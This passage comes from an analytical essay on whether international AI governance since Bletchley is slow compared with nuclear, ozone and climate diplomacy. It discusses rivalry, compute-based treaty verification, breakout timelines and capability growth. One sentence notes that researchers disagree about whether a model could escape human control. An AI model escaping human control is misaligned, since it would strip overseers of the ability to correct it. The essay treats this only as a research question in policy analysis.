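Observers of the United States and China are also pessimistic. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers about six weeks in mid-2026, when G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN held its first Global Dialogue, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. After the September summit in Washington, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition.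 Forecasts like these, made within the first three years, can easily be wrong, as the nuclear talks showed.

The most favorable account comes from Hickok and colleagues, UN supporters who work with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that proposed an international AI panel to the UN's advisory body. They see the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue as signs of growing agreement on an approach based on human rights. They also list initiatives that Guterres announced at the Dialogue in July, including a child safety pledge, an AI fund and a network to help countries build their skills. Some of these may do good, but none includes a call to draft an agreement on dangerous models.

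Only Röhrlich's judgment rests on historical comparison. She is right that the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to create, which fairly answers anyone who expected an AI inspectorate by 2026. The IAEA was founded in 1957, after the declaration of November 1945, and the same interval counted from Bletchley ends in 2035. But the length of the wait depends on the start date here too, since Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it existed less than four years later. Röhrlich adds that states adopted only the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. Negotiators learned which controls states would accept partly by arguing over drafts, and governments have not yet done this for general-purpose AI.

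## Whether the comparison is fair: rivalry, substitutes, monitoring and speed

The scores do not adjust for how hard each of the four problems is to negotiate. If AI is harder than the others, three years without a mandate may be the best competent diplomats could have managed, but if it is easier, the record is worse than the scores suggest.

Most of the published argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She collected the usual objections: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies build it, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and governments do not agree about its risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. She concluded that the comparison is still useful, because much of what scholars do with it does not depend on similarity.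 They can borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, or learn from the Baruch Plan what not to propose, without assuming that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

Her defense justifies borrowing ideas from the earlier cases, but it isn't enough to justify comparing their speed, because a large enough difference between the cases could explain why AI is behind. None of the historical cases had a binding international limit after three years either, so AI's main shortfall is that it has no mandate or draft. A difference therefore excuses the delay only if it gives governments a reason not to start drafting, and several of the best-known differences only make an agreement harder to finish.

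### Military rivalry

The United States and China both want AI for their armed forces, and history offers little hope that such states will restrain themselves. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Three treaties look like exceptions, and they explain each one away:

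- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans development outright. But germ weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The parties agreed on no verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly broke the treaty.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them. The superpowers had largely given up on weapons in space by then, and violations would have been easy to see.
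- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the deployment of missile defenses that would not have changed the balance of power. The United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

The record is sobering, but the rule is hard to test because almost every weapon has some alternative, so a historian can usually find a substitute after a treaty has succeeded. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Both kept missiles on submarines and aircraft, which can be counted as substitutes, so the treaty is not a clear counterexample.

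The rule also concerns limits on development, and AI diplomacy has not got that far. In January 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were already rivals, and the bomb had no substitute. They still agreed to set up a commission to propose controls, though their rivalry later ruined the talks.

The climate mandate of 1990 led to a treaty in under 17 months, even though it hid a deep disagreement. This weakens one possible defense of today's diplomats, that neither government meant to honor the 1946 mandate and that officials who decline to issue another are being honest about what they would accept. The defense still has some merit, since a mandate made on those terms is worth little.

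Rivals also have an easier option than limiting themselves, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few leading states keep the technology from spreading further, agree on norms for using it, and share its economic benefits with the countries that go without. They consider this the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology that has a strong precedent. Major powers like it because it protects their lead. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

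The United States and China could therefore work together to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states without giving up anything themselves. But Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

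Rivalry is a good excuse for not having a limit, but a weaker one for not holding any talks about a draft.

### Substitutes and the number of producers

DuPont could give up CFCs and hope to profit from selling their replacements, but an AI company that gave up its most capable model would have no equivalent product to sell. The nearest thing to a replacement would be a model that is about as useful and much safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers can make one class of systems reliably follow their creators' intentions, which no developer can yet guarantee. In that future, companies might see little reason to build systems outside that class for a modest gain in ability.

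This difference explains much of why Montreal was easier than an AI limit would be. It explains less about the mandate, because in 1990 the world had no cheap replacement for coal and oil either. Governments started the climate negotiations anyway and then took seven years to agree on limits.

Every country burns fossil fuels, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement among a handful of governments could cover most of the advanced chip industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison but also describes this narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The American company NVIDIA dominates chip design.

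The commentary responds that the concentration is temporary. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Anyone can download and modify many advanced models, and if those are good enough for most business and military purposes, controlling a few leading companies would achieve little.

If that is right, governments have reason to hurry, because a deal that needs few signatures today will need more later. The small number of producers therefore makes the lack of a mandate harder to excuse.

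Governments may also fear, with some justification, the economic cost of controls. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, recounts how the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Foreigners obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales to competitors abroad. The weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023. Vermeer advises against policies that set national security against economic strength. But the encryption rules failed partly because one country imposed them and companies elsewhere could take the business. An international agreement would be meant to prevent that, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

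### Checking compliance

The central technical objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. AI Frontiers describes the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials. A cartel needs something that only its members can supply, but anyone can copy a trained model indefinitely.

Vermeer compared how four earlier technologies stood on this and three other points.

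| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, when scientists first worked out rules for it. Vermeer concluded that "AI" covers too many things to match any one column. Institutions like those for nuclear technology would suit a system that poses broad risks, is expensive to build and depends on controllable hardware, while a low-risk system could be governed more lightly, like the Internet. If dangerous models become cheap to make on ordinary computers, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific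 bodies wrote the rules together.

The most capable models now match the nuclear column in the first three rows. Whether they match it in the fourth depends on whether chips can serve as the equivalent of uranium. Hatz reports that scholars who favor controlling chips accept two limits to the parallel. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than hidden uranium, and a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

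A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 computing operations. A data center that performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second would finish in about 29 days. One with a tenth of the chips would need about 290 days, but it would look much more like an ordinary commercial facility, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss it.

For a treaty of this kind to protect anyone, inspectors must find a violation and governments must stop it before the violator gains a decisive advantage:

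time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Baruch thought a country that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb. In the example above, a government with a large data center that openly broke an AI treaty could have its model within a month. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states would also consider how they would fare if the whole system collapsed. Military secrecy makes this worse, because a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, while an inspector can count shells in a warehouse without reducing their value.

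Other researchers are more hopeful about verification. In a 2023 study that Hatz summarizes, Mauricio Baker compared the task with nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than the verification inspectors have managed before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

American officials did not know how to police atomic energy in late 1945, so they appointed consultants to work it out. The countries that wrote the Montreal Protocol relied on the figures each country reported for itself. The difficulty of monitoring AI is a legitimate reason for having no limit on it, but it is also a reason to start the technical work early. A mandate would give officials and engineers a concrete agreement to design for.

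AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no obvious threshold to forbid, because its value rises gradually with performance. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. This is a good argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a weaker one against numerical limits. CFC output and carbon dioxide emissions also vary continuously, and negotiators agreed on percentages for them. The main difficulty with numerical limits on AI is that two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same harm whoever releases it.

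The commentary recommends different models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. On this view, governments were right not to seek a nuclear-style agency. But all three models rest on binding treaties, and the sea convention alone took nine years to negotiate. A government that wanted an aviation-style body for AI would still need to get a charter drafted.

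### Visible harm and scientific agreement

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Vermeer, writing in 2024, thought that pictures of the destroyed cities, later weapons tests and accidents such as Chernobyl had created a fear of nuclear technology that AI may never produce. Officials could also describe nuclear war in concrete detail, while accounts of an AI catastrophe were still vague in 2024. Vermeer doubted that speculative risks could support a strong consensus on rules.

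The lack of visible danger from AI excuses much of the slow progress on governing it when the comparison is with nuclear diplomacy, but much less when it is with ozone or climate diplomacy. In March 1977 nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and in 1990 climate scientists did not expect to detect human-caused warming clearly for a decade or more. Governments started the climate talks based on a prediction, so they do not need to see a danger before they ask for a draft agreement.

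Scientific agreement is a better explanation. Climate scientists in 1990 disagreed about how much and how soon the Earth would warm, but they were certain that greenhouse gases would warm it. AI researchers still disagree about whether a model could escape human control at all. They are closer to agreement on misuse, since a model can help someone build a biological weapon without having goals of its own. Governments could have started with misuse, the narrower danger.

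The history of genetic engineering supports starting with a narrow scope. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered microbes might spread cancer. Leading scientists voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes the success to a small scientific community and a dispute that was mostly technical.

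Neither condition held later for editing human embryos, which also raised ethical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but researchers disagreed about whether to call for another moratorium. A 2023 open letter proposing a pause in training the largest AI models was even less successful, and many of its own signatories ignored it.

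AI researchers are far more numerous than the biologists of 1975 and have much more money at stake, so a second Asilomar was never likely. But governments have already declared that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, which weakens any claim that they are waiting for the experts to agree.

### Private companies

Governments owned nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, so a president who wanted to give it up in a deal had no private owners to consult. Private companies build most advanced AI, and governments would have to regulate those companies to carry out any international commitment.

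Private companies also made CFCs and sold oil, however, and they delayed the ozone and climate agreements without preventing them. Companies influence AI governance too. During the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, the French company Mistral argued that strict rules on general-purpose models would hold back European firms trying to catch up, but the EU still adopted rules for those models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think private ownership may even help with monitoring. A government would probably resist letting foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but it has less reason to object when they visit a company. It might prefer to hire an independent monitor, whose reports a rival would find more believable than the government's own assurances. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not expect this to last, because they doubt governments will keep leaving the most powerful AI to companies.

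Courts in the United States may treat software as a form of speech. Vermeer notes that the question of whether software is speech undermined the legal basis for the encryption controls. That question could complicate an American law to carry out a treaty, but it does not prevent diplomats from negotiating one.

Private ownership makes slow progress on AI only slightly more excusable. The ozone and climate talks also dealt with privately owned industries, and they eventually succeeded. Private ownership does distinguish AI from the nuclear case, but the nuclear talks failed.

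### The treaty machinery of 1945 and 2023

When Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed their 1945 declaration on atomic energy, the UN Charter had been in force for three weeks and the General Assembly had never met. Diplomats had no standing body for the global environment, no experience with expert panels like the IPCC, and no standard method of adding protocols to a framework convention. By 2023 they had all of these. The General Assembly could have set up a negotiating committee on AI with a single resolution, as it did for the climate in 1990. The lack of a negotiating mandate for AI is therefore less excusable than it would have been in any of the earlier cases.

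The best reply is that the international bodies that negotiate treaties work less well than they used to. The Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for arms control, and its predecessors produced a major agreement every few years for decades, but then, by Emery-Xu and colleagues' count, none for more than a quarter of a century. Newer treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons went ahead without major powers. Much international regulation now happens through officials who share information and align their national rules, as banking supervisors do, and the network of AI testing institutes fits that pattern.

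More governments also take part in the negotiations. The UN had 51 members at the end of 1945 and now has 193, and the commission that debated the Baruch Plan had only twelve. A large membership slows the bargaining over details but does not make a mandate impossible. The General Assembly had 159 members when it set up the climate committee in 1990.

The decline of arms control is a serious excuse for failing to restrain the great powers, but it cannot explain why no government has formally proposed even a draft on AI. A lack of demand, and particularly American opposition to global governance, explains that better.

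### How much changes in three years

Three years is the same length of time in each case, but the problems grew at very different rates.

| Problem | Measure | Near the start | Near the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US warheads at year's end | 2 (1945) | 50 (1948) | 25 times as many |
| Ozone, from 1977 | Yearly output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 703,000 tonnes (1977) | 640,000 tonnes (1980) | Down 9% |
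| Ozone, from 1985 | The same | 703,000 tonnes (1985) | 797,000 tonnes (1988) | Up 13% |
| Climate | Yearly fossil carbon dioxide emissions | 21.9 billion tonnes (1988) | 23.2 billion tonnes (1991) | Up 6% |
| AI | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | More than 16 times as high |

The CFC figures come from the yearly totals in AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*. The carbon dioxide figures come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2019* (2019), which gives emissions in tonnes of carbon. Multiplying these by 3.664, the factor in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2024* (2024), converts them to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

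Yearly output understates some of these problems because CFCs and carbon dioxide accumulate in the atmosphere. For CFCs, the total ever made matters more than the amount made in one year. By the end of 1977, factories had produced about 9.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. In the next three years they added almost 2 million tonnes, about a fifth more, even though yearly output was falling.

The ozone rows also show that early diplomacy had little to do with the size of the problem. Output fell in the late 1970s, before governments had a draft treaty, partly because a few countries were ending most uses in spray cans. It rose between 1985 and 1988, while governments were negotiating and signing the Montreal Protocol, because its limits had not yet taken effect.

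The AI figure is the hardest to interpret. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as that of the human professional the client paid. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, and about 21 percent for two other leading models. The index covers only the last third of the three-year window. A model that does freelance work well is not necessarily dangerous, though the skills that let it finish long tasks alone would help it in a cyberattack.

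The amount of computing power sold is a quantity, which makes it more like the other measures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At their 1988 to 1991 growth rate, carbon dioxide emissions would take more than 140 years to grow by the same factor as the computing power sold would in three years at that pace.

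The American nuclear arsenal grew even faster, doubling about every eight months, although from a tiny base. By this measure, officials in 1946 faced a danger that was growing as quickly as AI, and they had two rival plans to consider within eight months.

### Two standards of speed

The complaint that AI governance is too slow could mean that governments have achieved less than they usually do in the same amount of time, or that their measures will arrive after the danger has become too great for them to work. Matching the usual pace would be only weak evidence that the measures will arrive in time.

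The climate convention took five years and three months to go from the first joint text to entry into force. At the same pace, counted from Bletchley, an AI convention would take effect in February 2029, which would be normal timing. Over such a period, yearly emissions would rise by about 11 percent at their 1988 to 1991 growth rate, while quarterly sales of AI computing power would rise about 120-fold at their growth rate since 2024. Sales growth may well slow, as it already has since 2023, but even a much lower rate would leave the AI negotiators facing a different problem from the one they began with.

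The historical cases confirm that the two standards are independent. The first nuclear talks began remarkably quickly compared with other diplomacy, but they failed when judged against the danger, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb before any agreement existed. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the following year, and it set no numerical limit on the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons.

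Ozone diplomacy was slow in elapsed time but did better relative to the growth of the industry it had to control. Output of the two main CFCs was slightly lower in 1988 than at its 1974 peak, so a decade of hesitation had not left negotiators with a larger industry to restrain. By 2000 output was 96 percent below its 1988 level, according to AFEAS. The delay still did harm, since the Antarctic ozone hole opened in the meantime, but governments had more time to act than they may have with AI.

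Partial measures also become outdated sooner when the danger grows quickly. As developers get more from the same computing power, models below the EU's training threshold will be able to do what only models above it could do when the law was written, unless officials keep revising the threshold. Reviews every few years, like those under the Montreal Protocol, would probably be too slow. The best historical analogy may also change faster than researchers can study it, according to Hatz, who observes that scholars moved within a few years from comparing AI with the invention of the bomb to comparing it with later controls on the spread of nuclear weapons.

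### Whether faster change brings agreement sooner

Rapid progress might also help diplomacy. Carbon dioxide mostly harms people who will live long after today's ministers leave office, whereas an official who expects dangerous AI within two years will have to answer for it. Sudden change also makes governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Hatz, citing Zaidi and Dafoe's history, notes that American officials seriously discussed giving up their monopoly on the bomb in the first years after Hiroshima. Vermeer likewise thinks a serious incident could win support for a pause in AI research, an idea most people ignored in 2023.

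Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, however, that states will find limits easiest to accept before any of them has pulled far ahead or developed abilities it wants to hide. Fast change shortens that period. Once one country has a large lead, its rival can offer little that would make limits worth accepting. A leader who believes the rival will never catch up has no reason to bargain. Truman insisted that the Soviets would never build a bomb, although Oppenheimer had argued persuasively that they soon would.

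Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap on the leaders could backfire by keeping more competitors close behind them, each tempted to cheat or cut safety work to win. Stafford and colleagues, whose formal model of technology races Hatz reviews, likewise find closely matched rivals especially dangerous. Near-equal rivals may therefore be the most likely to race without an agreement, though they may also be the most likely to sign one.

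The nuclear case partly supports each side. The shock of the bomb produced a mandate in less than six months, but the rapid growth of the American arsenal did not bring the American and Soviet governments closer to a deal. There is little evidence so far for AI. During the 13 months between the two Remote Labor Index scores, the United States and China resumed their talks on AI and agreed to set up an incident channel. They moved faster than in the previous two years, perhaps partly because of the technology, but they were also repairing their trade relations at the time. If rapid technical progress does hasten agreement, the next sign should be an instruction to draft common rules, which neither government has yet proposed.
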